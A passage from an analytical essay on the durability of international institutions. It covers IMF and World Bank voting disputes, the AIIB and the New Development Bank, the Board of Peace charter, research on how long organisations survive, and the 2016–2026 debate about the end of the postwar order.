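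The Fund and the World Bank are a good test of this theory because they have the same members and very similar rules but work in different fields. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but only the fifth-largest vote at the Fund. It campaigned at both institutions for more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money if refused. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place at the Fund until 1992, when it tied with Germany. Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* reports that bargaining outcomes at the two institutions diverged sharply, as the theory predicts.

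The comparison holds membership and rules constant but can't control for the value of a vote. If votes at the Fund are worth more, Britain and France had a stronger reason to resist Japan there, whatever its outside options. Leaving also doesn't always bring quick results. The United States withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the mid-1980s after failing to get more say for the largest contributors, but Lipscy dates serious reform there to 1999.

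Morse and Keohane examine what happens when an international institution does not adjust. Dissatisfied states or other actors may use another institution, old or new, to challenge it, which Morse and Keohane call "contested multilateralism". In their account, a group with a good outside option should normally get a concession, since the institution it challenges stands to lose authority. It may get none if others doubt its threat to use that option, or if members who would lose from the change block it.

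In one case, an outside challenge changed the Security Council's own procedures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council quickly added nearly 100 names to a list of people and organisations whose assets every state had to freeze, without giving those listed a hearing. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi on the list, sued in the European courts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to him, which put at risk the ability of 27 countries to carry out the Council's orders. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has stood unless the sanctions committee agrees by consensus to overrule it. By 2013 the Council had removed 26 people through this process and refused to remove three.

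### Two new development banks

China, the largest economy unhappy with its votes, helped found the BRICS countries' New Development Bank (NDB), which opened in 2015, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016.

| | AIIB | NDB |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised capital | $100 billion | $100 billion, of which the founders subscribed $50 billion |
| Members | 57 founders, 102 approved by 2020 | Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, later joined by several others |
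| Votes | China 26.6% in 2020 | Equal among the five founders |
| Protection for founders | Major decisions need 75% of votes, so China can block them | The five together can never fall below 55% |

After complaining for years about privileges written into older institutions, the founders wrote new ones for themselves. China's position at the AIIB closely resembles the American position at the IMF, but with a larger margin. Higashikokubaru (2015), in *AIIB Voting Power*, calculated that China's share at the AIIB slightly exceeded the combined share of the United States and Japan at the Asian Development Bank.

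Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, treat the AIIB as a signal to the World Bank's main shareholders. If China had only wanted more infrastructure in Asia, it could have put more money into the Asian Development Bank, which spent over half its budget on infrastructure. A new bank was expensive and might have attracted few members, especially as the United States was urging its allies to stay out. By founding it anyway, China showed that its dissatisfaction was serious. Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined despite the American campaign.

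The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) has been more of a partner to the World Bank than a rival. It modelled its rules on the World Bank's because its European members wanted familiar standards. The two banks signed cooperation agreements, and a significant share of the AIIB's early projects were joint loans supervised by the World Bank. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the AIIB and the New Development Bank (NDB) both stopped new lending in Russia, although Russia was a founder of the NDB with a fifth of its capital. Both banks borrow on international markets, so they could not easily ignore Western sanctions.

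The evidence that the AIIB sped up reform at the World Bank is weak. China's share there has roughly doubled since shortly before 2010, but so has its share at the IMF, which has no comparable rival. According to an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the United States and Japan stand in the way of a larger share for China, the United States because it considers any meaningful increase unacceptable and Japan because it wants to keep second place. This fits Morse and Keohane's account, since China had a credible alternative and other members blocked the concession. It fits Lipscy's theory less well, though he also expects members to leave for other institutions when a competitive institution fails to adjust. China has left only partly, and Wang and Sampson (2022), in *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, describe it as pressing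 for change inside the old banks while building new ones outside.

### The Board of Peace

The newest parallel institution came from the United States, which has the strongest position in the old ones. In October 2025 Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza under a 20-point American plan. On 17 November the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which authorised an international force and welcomed a "Board of Peace" to oversee Gaza's transitional government and reconstruction. Thirteen members voted for it. Russia and China abstained, which would have defeated the resolution if the Charter's requirement for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members were read literally.

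Trump and other leaders signed the Board of Peace's charter at Davos on 22 January 2026. The White House announced that Trump had ratified it but did not include the text (Just Security, *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace*, 2026), which the Times of Israel had already published. The charter never mentions Gaza and refers to conflicts in general (Magid, *Full text*, 2026), but the Security Council's mandate for the Board covers only Gaza and expires at the end of 2027.

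The charter gives its chairman far more power than the UN Charter gives any permanent member.

| | Permanent member of the Security Council | Chairman of the Board of Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the position | Five named states | Donald Trump, by name |
| Power to block | Can veto non-procedural decisions | Must approve every decision of the members |
| Power to act alone | None | Issues resolutions, creates and dissolves subsidiary bodies, settles what the charter means |
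| Membership | Can veto admission and expulsion | Invites states, renews their terms and can remove them unless two thirds of members object |
| Succession | No rule | Names his own successor |
| Amendments | Must ratify | Must confirm |

Trump can lose the chair only if he resigns or if the Executive Board, whose members he appoints and can dismiss, unanimously finds him incapacitated. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a US official confirmed he could stay on after leaving the White House, although a later president could name a different American representative. The United States could then belong to a body whose chairman it did not control. The chairman can dissolve the Board whenever he likes, and it lapses at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November. The first such year-end falls just as the Council's mandate for Gaza runs out.

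The Board's member states have one vote each and serve terms of up to three years, which the chairman can renew. A state that pays more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the time limit. Members can leave immediately and need not join any mission. According to Just Security, the Board cannot require anyone to pay.

Egypt, Turkey, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan joined the Board of Peace early without paying for permanent places, according to JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026). The board's own member list includes Israel, Indonesia, Argentina and Belarus, but not Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany or India. The news site LatestLY reported that Britain and several other European allies declined to sign at Davos because Trump had invited Putin. Putin offered to pay the $1 billion from Russian assets frozen in the United States, an idea JURIST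 considered a non-starter.

The defence of the Board begins with its charter, whose preamble calls for "a more nimble and effective international peace-building body" and the courage to depart from institutions that have failed. This defence has some merit, because the Council had done little to stop the war in Gaza and the United States has influence over Israel that no UN official has. Any invited state that can pay can also have a permanent place on the Board, whereas no state can buy a permanent seat on the Council. But the Council had failed partly because the United States vetoed repeated calls for a ceasefire, so the defenders' complaint is partly about American policy.

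JURIST objects that the chairman resembles a sole proprietor. The other members can all vote for a proposal and still lose, and he makes the final ruling in any dispute about his powers. By contrast, a permanent member of the Security Council can stop the other fourteen from acting but cannot act in their name.

Concentrating so much authority in one office has not yet produced quick results. At the Board's first meeting in February, Trump promised $10 billion of American money, but CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will contribute $10 billion to Board of Peace* (2026) reported that the source of the funds was unclear. In September the Board published a six-month plan costing $2.45 billion and estimated that Gaza would need more than $100 billion over the longer term. ABC News' *Trump's Board of Peace proposes $2.45 billion blueprint to begin Gaza reconstruction* (2026) reported that rebuilding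 had not begun and that Israeli forces held about 60 per cent of the territory, more than when the ceasefire started.

By the end of November, Hamas still had not disarmed, and the committee of Palestinian administrators that was supposed to govern Gaza had yet to enter it, according to Xinhua's *Trump meets Gaza "Board of Peace" members amid stalled peace plan* (2026). The White House spoke of "great strides". *Trump, Board of Peace officials meet on Gaza plan, says source* (Holland and Bogage, 2026) reports that Israel had just approved a limited deployment of foreign troops, who might arrive as soon as January. Most of the delay comes from Israel and Hamas, and a better charter would probably not have prevented it. Still, the Board was supposed to succeed where slower institutions had not, and after ten months it has not done so.

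### Relief or replacement

Workarounds have mostly helped the old bodies survive without changing their rules. The abstention practice removed one reason to amend Article 27, and the AIIB gave China an institution to lead without leaving the World Bank. Even powerful states have kept returning to the old bodies for legal authority. The United States could have set up the Board of Peace without the Security Council, but it sought a resolution first, and the Council's approval made it easier for other governments to send troops. The workarounds have not ended the demand for reform. China, for example, still wants more votes at the IMF.

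The effect on relevance varies more. The World Bank lost little relevance when it gained a partner that follows its standards. The Security Council lost more over Kosovo, because its main power is to decide when force is lawful, and each war without its approval makes the next one easier to justify. The Board of Peace has not yet managed to carry out its existing mandate, but it could do similar damage if it took on other conflicts without one, as its charter allows.

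Going round an institution also takes money or military power, which limits who can do it. China committed nearly $30 billion in capital to the AIIB, most of it payable only if the bank needs it, and the war over Kosovo relied heavily on the American air force. Small states can use the General Assembly without much of either, but they get only a recommendation or a debate. African countries have 54 votes to help carry an emergency session, but no comparable means of building a rival to the Council.

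## How long international organisations usually last

The UN, the IMF and the NPT are famous partly because they have lasted, so judging by them alone would make international institutions look more durable than they are. Political scientists have therefore traced hundreds of organisations, including many that hardly anyone remembers. Most of this work measures how long organisations survive, and there is much less evidence on how rigid they are.

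### How many have died

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. About half of these ended within twenty years, and on average they lasted 23 years. That average excludes the 343 organisations that still existed, so it is not the expected lifespan of an intergovernmental organisation.

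Her broad definition of death includes 61 organisations that were replaced by a substantially different successor, as the League of Nations was, and 40 that merged with or were absorbed by another body. Members dissolved 58 outright and let 48 lapse into inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

A quarter of existing international organisations ended in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The share was 5 per cent in the 1980s and rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. A follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading reason organisations end. Still, of the 47 that existed in 1914, 31 survived the First World War and 18 of those also survived the Second. The survivors tended to do technical work for members all over the world. Two of them, the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and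 the Universal Postal Union (1874), are still running.

Regional organisations were much more fragile than global ones. At any given age, a European organisation was about seven times as likely to die as a global one. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, though this may partly be because failing organisations lose members. The risk of death was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at about age fifty.

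### Which organisations survive pressure

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) used a narrower definition of death that excludes organisations replaced by a successor or absorbed into another body. Of its 150 organisations, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had been absorbed. The study tested whether an organisation's design or the pressures on it better explained these deaths.

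The size of the secretariat mattered most. In their models, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff faced about a tenth to a quarter of a smaller one's risk of death. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Wars between members, economic decline and shifts in power among members had no clear effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, because a world war or the collapse of a superpower is a much bigger shock than most of the events these variables cover.

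The staffing result may be exaggerated. Debre and Dijkstra lacked exact staff numbers for a third of their sample, mostly organisations that had failed, and they classed a body as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. States may also give large secretariats to the organisations they already intend to keep, a question Debre and Dijkstra leave open.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, looked at all 534 organisations in a standard dataset. They called an organisation "major" if it had half the world's states as members, strong powers such as binding adjudication, or at least 50 staff.

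| | Organisations | Died (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | 26 |
| Half or more of the world's states as members | 50 | 12 |
| Strong powers | 45 | 13 |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 5 |
| At least 300 staff | 49 | 2 |
| Large membership, strong powers and at least 50 staff | 11 | 0 |
| Major (any of the three tests) | 153 | 10 |
| Minor (none of the three tests) | 381 | 33 |

Checking individual cases raised the number of dead major organisations from 16 to 21, or about 14 per cent. None of the organisations that pass all three tests has died, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only eleven of them. Even if each had a 12 per cent chance of dying, all eleven would survive about a quarter of the time.

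### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can keep its offices open for decades without making progress on its goals. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organisations zombies. She studied 70 organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She counted one as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as their economies, distance and shared languages would predict. An active organisation whose members traded less than that was a zombie, and one that the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left out or listed as inactive was dead. By these tests, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

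Trade is a crude test of an organisation's success because it depends on much else, and it misses organisations that succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but developed what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. The 38 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to security or health organisations, though it does show how misleading a simple count of survivors can be.

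Gray also found that zombies were more common where the secretariat had little independence or was based in a city where few people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its staff there. The Caribbean Community, for example, has struggled to recruit senior staff to Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when the organisation was founded.

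Researchers can disagree about whether a particular organisation is dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped holding summits in 1994 because of conflict among its members. Gray counts it as alive again in 2013, after a meeting that followed the Arab Spring. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead, on the grounds that it has not met since 2007.

Gray (2026) warns in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* against treating every quiet period as failure, because a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve legal authority and working contacts until governments need them. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The organisation had little to do when the aid ran out, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which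 took on economic data, country reviews and development assistance.

### Why organisations persist

Governments have a reason to keep an international organisation if its trained staff, case law and working habits suit another task. The money they spent founding it is a familiar explanation for persistence but a weak one, because they cannot recover that money whether or not they keep the organisation. NATO, the Western military alliance, had a command structure that it could use for crisis management after the Cold War. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but its members closed it in 1952. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that the members treated its assets as sunk costs once the original need for it had faded.

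An organisation also becomes more useful as more states use it. Each new member trains officials and adapts its laws to the common rules, which makes those rules more valuable to everyone else. A rival starts without these users, and no government wants to be the first to switch. A country that left the Universal Postal Union for a better-designed alternative would have few partners to exchange letters with. This effect fits the good record of large, old, global bodies, but more than a third of all organisations have died, which would be hard to explain if the effect were equally strong everywhere.

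Staff have their own reasons to keep an organisation going, including their salaries and pensions. A large secretariat can broker compromises, look for new tasks and find allies among the members. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments for more money and kept working. The link between staff numbers and survival supports this explanation but does not prove that staff cause organisations to survive.

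The difficulty of agreeing on a replacement can protect even an organisation that all its members dislike. Suppose the present body is worth E to its members and a new one would be worth N. The members have a probability p of agreeing on the new one, negotiations cost C either way, and if they fail, the old body continues. Trying is worthwhile only if:

p × (N − E) > C

If the new body would be worth 20 per cent more than the old one and the chance of agreement is one in four, the expected gain is 5 per cent of the old body's value. If the members would lose more than that by negotiating, they should keep the old body.

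The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Debre and Dijkstra found that states were less likely to replace organisations with elaborate institutions, which are hard to negotiate. But states were more likely to replace organisations whose members disagreed, although disagreement should make a replacement harder to negotiate. Perhaps disagreement also makes the old organisation less valuable. With only 16 replacements in the sample, neither result is very firm.

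Most of these forces help an organisation survive but do not stop its rules or work from changing. Staff looking for new tasks usually want a wider mandate. In the 1950s, the World Bank mainly lent for individual projects and did little economic research. Under George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, it made research and policy analysis central to its lending but kept its system of weighted votes. Other organisations have changed how they make decisions. Debre and Dijkstra cite a finding that 19 of 51 organisations greatly increased their pooling of authority, which includes majority voting, between 1975 and 2010. Large changes in decision rules are therefore fairly common, although the Security Council veto has not changed greatly.

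### Time limits and ways out

Founders who are unsure about the future can allow for that uncertainty in an agreement's terms. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 70 per cent had a withdrawal clause, and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation in specified circumstances without leaving. About half of security treaties have a fixed term. The typical agreement in her sample does not create an organisation, so it is closer to the NPT than to the UN or the IMF.

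*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Koremenos, explains fixed terms as a form of insurance. A state may accept a bargain today but fear that changing circumstances will make it a bad one. A time limit caps the possible loss, though it means having to negotiate again. Her data fit this account. States choose fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome. For example, the NPT was originally limited to 25 years because allies and neutrals worried about binding themselves for ever.

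A government that cannot predict pressure from its own voters or industries may sign a trade agreement only if an escape clause lets it suspend some obligations temporarily. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that such clauses make cooperation more durable, because a government under pressure can use one and later resume its obligations instead of breaking the agreement.

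Whether flexible terms help organisations survive is less clear. Debre and Dijkstra found no effect from withdrawal clauses, vague mandates, or amendment and sunset clauses, although they had expected these to help. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of dying in roughly their first ten years and a lower risk later. These results are weak evidence about rigidity, partly because about three quarters of organisations have explicit amendment and withdrawal provisions, which leaves little variation to study. Debre and Dijkstra also recorded only whether a treaty could be amended, not how hard it was to amend. The UN Charter, whose amendments any of five states can block, therefore counts the same as a treaty that a simple majority can change.

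National constitutions provide a better test of amendment rules. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied constitutions written since 1789. They found that the typical one lasted less than twenty years and that only about one in five reached fifty. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed or involved more of society. The US Constitution is an exception because it is both very old and very hard to amend, but American courts have changed what it means in practice.

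Rigidity may shorten the life of a national constitution but leave an international organisation in place and unable to change. A new government or a constituent assembly can throw out a rigid constitution, sometimes within weeks. Nobody can do that to the UN Charter, because many governments would have to join a replacement, including at least some of those whose privileges it would remove.

### The UN, the IMF and the NPT against the base rates

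The UN and the IMF have most of the features associated with survival. Both have nearly all the world's states as members, employ thousands of staff, and have passed the age at which the risk of death levels off. The UN also has a broad mandate, and organisations with a narrow one were more likely to die. It is therefore not very surprising that both have lasted eight decades. The evidence is slightly circular, because Debre and Dijkstra added several prominent organisations, including the UN and the IMF, to their random sample by hand.

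None of these studies tested whether a veto or weighted votes help an organisation survive. Organisations can last a long time without either. The Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union are both older than the UN, give each member one vote and regularly revise their rules. But a great power has much less to fear from a decision about postage than from one about war, so these examples do not disprove the argument that a security body needs a veto. The League did not last, even though it had a large staff, a broad mandate and members on every inhabited continent.

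*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that leave. It also finds that organisations tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power, which often returns after reforms. This is mildly reassuring about a single large country leaving the UN or the IMF, but it may not apply to the United States, which is more than a regional power and is the IMF's largest shareholder.

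The NPT fits these comparisons poorly because it has no secretariat of its own, although the IAEA, which has a large staff, carries out its inspections. Its membership is almost universal, which probably helps it last. Its withdrawal clause is ordinary, and there is no good evidence that such clauses affect how long an institution lasts. By Gray's measures of meetings and output, its review conferences look stagnant, since they still meet but have not agreed on a substantive outcome since 2010. It would be wrong to call the whole treaty a zombie, however, because the separate inspections have continued in most member states.

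## The debate over whether the postwar order is ending, 2016–2026

Writing about the end of the postwar order became common after 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans first elected Donald Trump. It became more urgent after Trump returned to office in January 2025. A year later Canada's prime minister said in Davos that the old order was not coming back. Yet in December 2026 the UN, the IMF and the NPT still existed, with the same privileged members. People on different sides of this debate are often talking about different things.

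### The institutions and the liberal order

The "liberal international order" is a looser idea than the postwar settlement, which consists of legal texts with members and amendment rules. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* describes the order as a system of American-led alliances, multilateral institutions, relatively open trade and the defence of norms such as sovereignty and non-aggression. It reports a growing consensus among Americans that this order is "dead and buried". Only one part of that description refers to formal institutions. The UN Charter does not require low tariffs or American troops in Germany, and two of the five states with vetoes have had illiberal governments for most of the UN's history.

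The UN Charter system and the liberal order overlap most on the use of force. Article 2 of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory, and defenders of the liberal order count that rule among its main achievements. A war of conquest therefore damages both, whereas a tariff or a quarrel within NATO damages only the liberal order.

### Ikenberry and Mearsheimer

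The best-known case for the order's survival comes from G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton. In *After Victory* (2001), he argued that a state that has just won a great war does better to limit its own power. If it accepts rules and consults its allies, weaker states have less reason to fear it and will help keep the order going after the winner's power has declined. In a 2018 essay, he added that the order was a collection of many institutions rather than a single American structure. Countries that dislike one part may depend on another, as China depends on open markets for its exports.

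In a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that the order's collapse had become more likely because the American government was actively trying to dismantle it. He noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators in January 2025 that other countries were using the order against the United States. But Ikenberry still thought its institutions were "very hard to kill". Canada, Japan, South Korea and western Europe have their own reasons to maintain them, and a later American president could rejoin.

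This explains why other states stay in the order, but it is less able to explain why the leading state turned against an order designed to suit it. Ikenberry concedes that the order has worked best when a powerful state thought supporting the rules was in its own interest. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, goes further and argues that international rules depend crucially on a leading power willing to enforce them, as Britain once did and the United States did after 1945. He accepts that states keep many agreements without enforcement because stable relations suit them. If both points are right, agreements on post and radio frequencies should outlast American leadership more easily than the ban on conquest.

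John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Bound to Fail* (2019) that the liberal order would destroy itself. He dated that order from the end of the Cold War, because the earlier American-led order had covered only one side of a divided world. In his view, a liberal order can exist only while one liberal state is so strong that it need not worry about rivals. Such a state will try to spread democracy, sometimes by force, but local nationalism will usually defeat the effort. Some of its workers will lose their jobs to open trade and turn against the order. Open trade will also make a rival such as China rich, which will end the dominance that made the order possible.

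Events have supported much of Mearsheimer's argument, especially about the backlash among American voters. But he expected the United States to lead a close bloc of allies against China, and in 2025 and 2026 it put tariffs on those allies and pressed Denmark to give up Greenland. His theory also does not predict the end of the postwar settlement. He expected a thin set of global institutions to survive because rival great powers still need to cooperate on matters such as arms control and the world economy. He and Ikenberry disagree much more about the liberal order than about whether the UN will still exist.

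### Whether there was a liberal order to lose

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, argued in *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the order had never been as universal as its admirers claimed. It served the West and its allies fairly well, while many other countries experienced it through intervention and unequal bargains. He expected it to be followed by a world in which no single power sets the rules, which he called "multiplex" after cinemas that show several films at once.

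McFaul, in *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet*, uses much of this history to argue against despair. He writes that the old system was not very liberal, became international only for a few years and was rarely orderly, so people who romanticise it expect too much of the present one. Aydıntaşbaş, Hass and colleagues (2026), in *Who(se) rules?*, similarly point out that states were renegotiating who makes decisions well before Trump's second term. The Security Council's record supports them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all used force in defiance of the UN in the autumn of 1956, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's permission, so a new war without its approval is weak evidence that an era has ended.

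### "A rupture, not a transition"

Several heads of government have nonetheless described a break in the postwar order. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on almost every country, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the era of rules-based globalisation and free trade was over. The fullest statement is *Davos 2026*, in which Canada's prime minister, Carney (2026), said the world was in the midst of "a rupture, not a transition".

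Carney borrowed a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel about a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window. The greengrocer doesn't believe it, but he wants to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because every other shopkeeper does the same. Carney said countries like Canada had behaved like the greengrocer. They knew the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, but they kept quiet because American power provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He said that bargain had failed once great powers began to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He wanted middle-sized countries to "take their signs down" and form different coalitions for different problems.

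Carney's speech was partly an argument for Canada's new trade and defence policy. It may also have helped bring about the change it described, since by its own logic a system that rests on pretence weakens when a prominent member stops pretending. But his claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. He declared the bargain with the United States dead. He called the UN and the World Trade Organization (WTO) only "under threat", and he repeated Canada's commitment to the UN Charter's limits on force.

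Others spread the blame more widely. West (2026) reports in *After the unravelling* that Thomas Wright, a former official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, believes China, Russia and the United States each deliberately abandoned restraints that had held the system together. *The Postwar Liberal International Order in Transition* focuses on the United States, which it says has arguably abandoned its own system through economic coercion, military force and the creation of rival institutions such as the Board of Peace.

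### American withdrawals and the UN's money

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization. On 4 February he withdrew it from the UN Human Rights Council and barred American funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), which covered 66 more bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) counts 31 UN entities among them, including UN Women and the 1992 convention on climate change. According to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, the United States will also leave UNESCO in December 2026, for the third time.

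Trump did not take the United States out of the institutions that give it a privileged position. It remains in the UN, the IMF, the World Bank and the NPT. Privilege can't be the whole reason it stays, because it also belongs to technical agencies where it has one vote like every other member. It threatened to leave one of these, the Universal Postal Union, in 2018, but stayed after the members let it charge more for delivering foreign parcels.

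The unpaid dues have probably hurt the UN more than the departures. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the regular budget and about 26 per cent of peacekeeping costs. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reports that the country paid nothing in 2025. It paid $160 million in February 2026, after Secretary-General Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", and in August it told Congress it would pay another $850 million, including $725 million for the regular budget. Its regular-budget arrears fell from $2.04 billion in April to $1.31 billion at the end of September, so the $725 million had probably arrived. It still owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

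The combined debt of $4.26 billion is close to two years of American dues at current rates. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, and the United States came close to losing its vote in the late 1990s. If it did lose that vote, it would still keep its veto in the Security Council, because the veto does not depend on paying dues under the Charter.

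Other members are also behind on their dues. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) put the total owed at more than $6.5 billion in September. China pays in full but late. It finished paying its 2024 dues on 27 December of that year, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget by about 7 per cent, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. Some accounts say 15 per cent, but *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) explains that this was the cut Guterres had proposed. By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, and Guterres was asking for a further cut of 1.2 per cent for 2027, according to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026).

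A UN budget rule made the shortage worse. For 75 years, the UN had to credit unspent money back to its members at the end of each budget period, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the General Assembly changed the rule in June for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, likened the change to getting a boat to the coast for repair without making it strong enough to keep sailing.

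### War, arms control and trade

The most serious breach of the Charter's ban on conquest has been in Ukraine. Permanent members had invaded other countries before, but Russia has openly annexed a neighbour's land, in 2014 and again in 2022. A General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine received 141 votes in March 2022. Another in February 2025 received only 93, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

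Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, and American vetoes had repeatedly stopped the Security Council from demanding a ceasefire. The United States and Israel have also attacked Iran twice without the Council's authority. Russia in 2022 and the United States in 2025 each told the Council that they were acting in self-defence, which the UN Charter permits. Both evidently still wanted a legal justification, but the rule does not seem to have restrained them.

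New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and nothing has replaced it. New START was a bilateral treaty and never part of the postwar settlement, but its loss weakens the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT's non-nuclear members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers. The NPT's review conference also failed, three months after New START expired.

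In trade, the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States, under presidents of both parties, has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a dispute can now stall it by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil, Japan and others have set up a substitute for disputes among themselves. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who heads the WTO, estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place on the organisation's standard terms, down from about 80 per cent.

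### What still works

No state has left the UN since Indonesia rejoined in 1966. The organisation still runs 11 peacekeeping missions with more than 44,000 people from over 110 countries, down from more than 100,000 soldiers and police a decade earlier. Its 15 specialised agencies still operate, and the United States belongs to 11 of them. The Security Council still adopts enforcement resolutions when its permanent members have little at stake.

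The record on sanctions is more mixed. A 2015 resolution lifted UN sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal, but any of the governments that had made the deal with Iran could restore them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025. Because restoring the sanctions required no vote, Russia and China could not use their vetoes as permanent members to stop it, as the drafters had intended. The two governments instead declared the move invalid and refused to enforce the sanctions.

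The Council has had trouble even with the routine duty of recommending a new secretary-general. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. At the Council's tenth straw poll on his successor, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the support of 11 of the 15 members, but two permanent members opposed her, as ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports. The UN may start 2027 under a caretaker.

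### Telling decline from adaptation

Nye (2025) cautioned that world order is a matter of degree and that nobody may know until 2029, when Trump's term ends, whether this is a new period or another cyclical disruption. Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Withholding dues, for instance, can be a step towards leaving the UN or a way of bargaining with it. In the late 1990s Congress agreed to pay American arrears in return for reforms, and the UN lowered the American share of the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes a similar offer in April 2026, when the Trump administration reportedly promised to pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts. If the United States pays once it has got most of what it asked for, the episode will resemble the 1990s, but if it sets new conditions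 each time, it is probably leaving gradually.

Another way to distinguish adaptation from decline is to see whether someone else takes over the work when an institution shrinks. If the order is adapting, its tasks should move to new places or new funders rather than go undone. Trade disputes look like adaptation, since a large group of countries built a replacement for the appeals body. Nuclear arms control looks like decline, and so does much of peacekeeping, where no group of countries has made up for the missing American money. Ikenberry's theory predicts that middle powers will take over more of this work, but so far they have mostly accepted smaller budgets.

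A later American government's actions will also be evidence, though limited. The United States has left UNESCO and rejoined before. But Ikenberry expects that even a friendly successor to Trump would face lasting suspicion, because other governments now know that American voters can elect such a president twice. Rejoining the institutions it has left would not by itself restore other governments' earlier willingness to rely on the United States.

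Judged by the three senses of durability, the postwar settlement has changed very unevenly.

| | Survival | Rigidity | Relevance in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 members, none leaving | Permanent seats and veto unchanged | Low in wars that involve a permanent member or its close ally, higher elsewhere |
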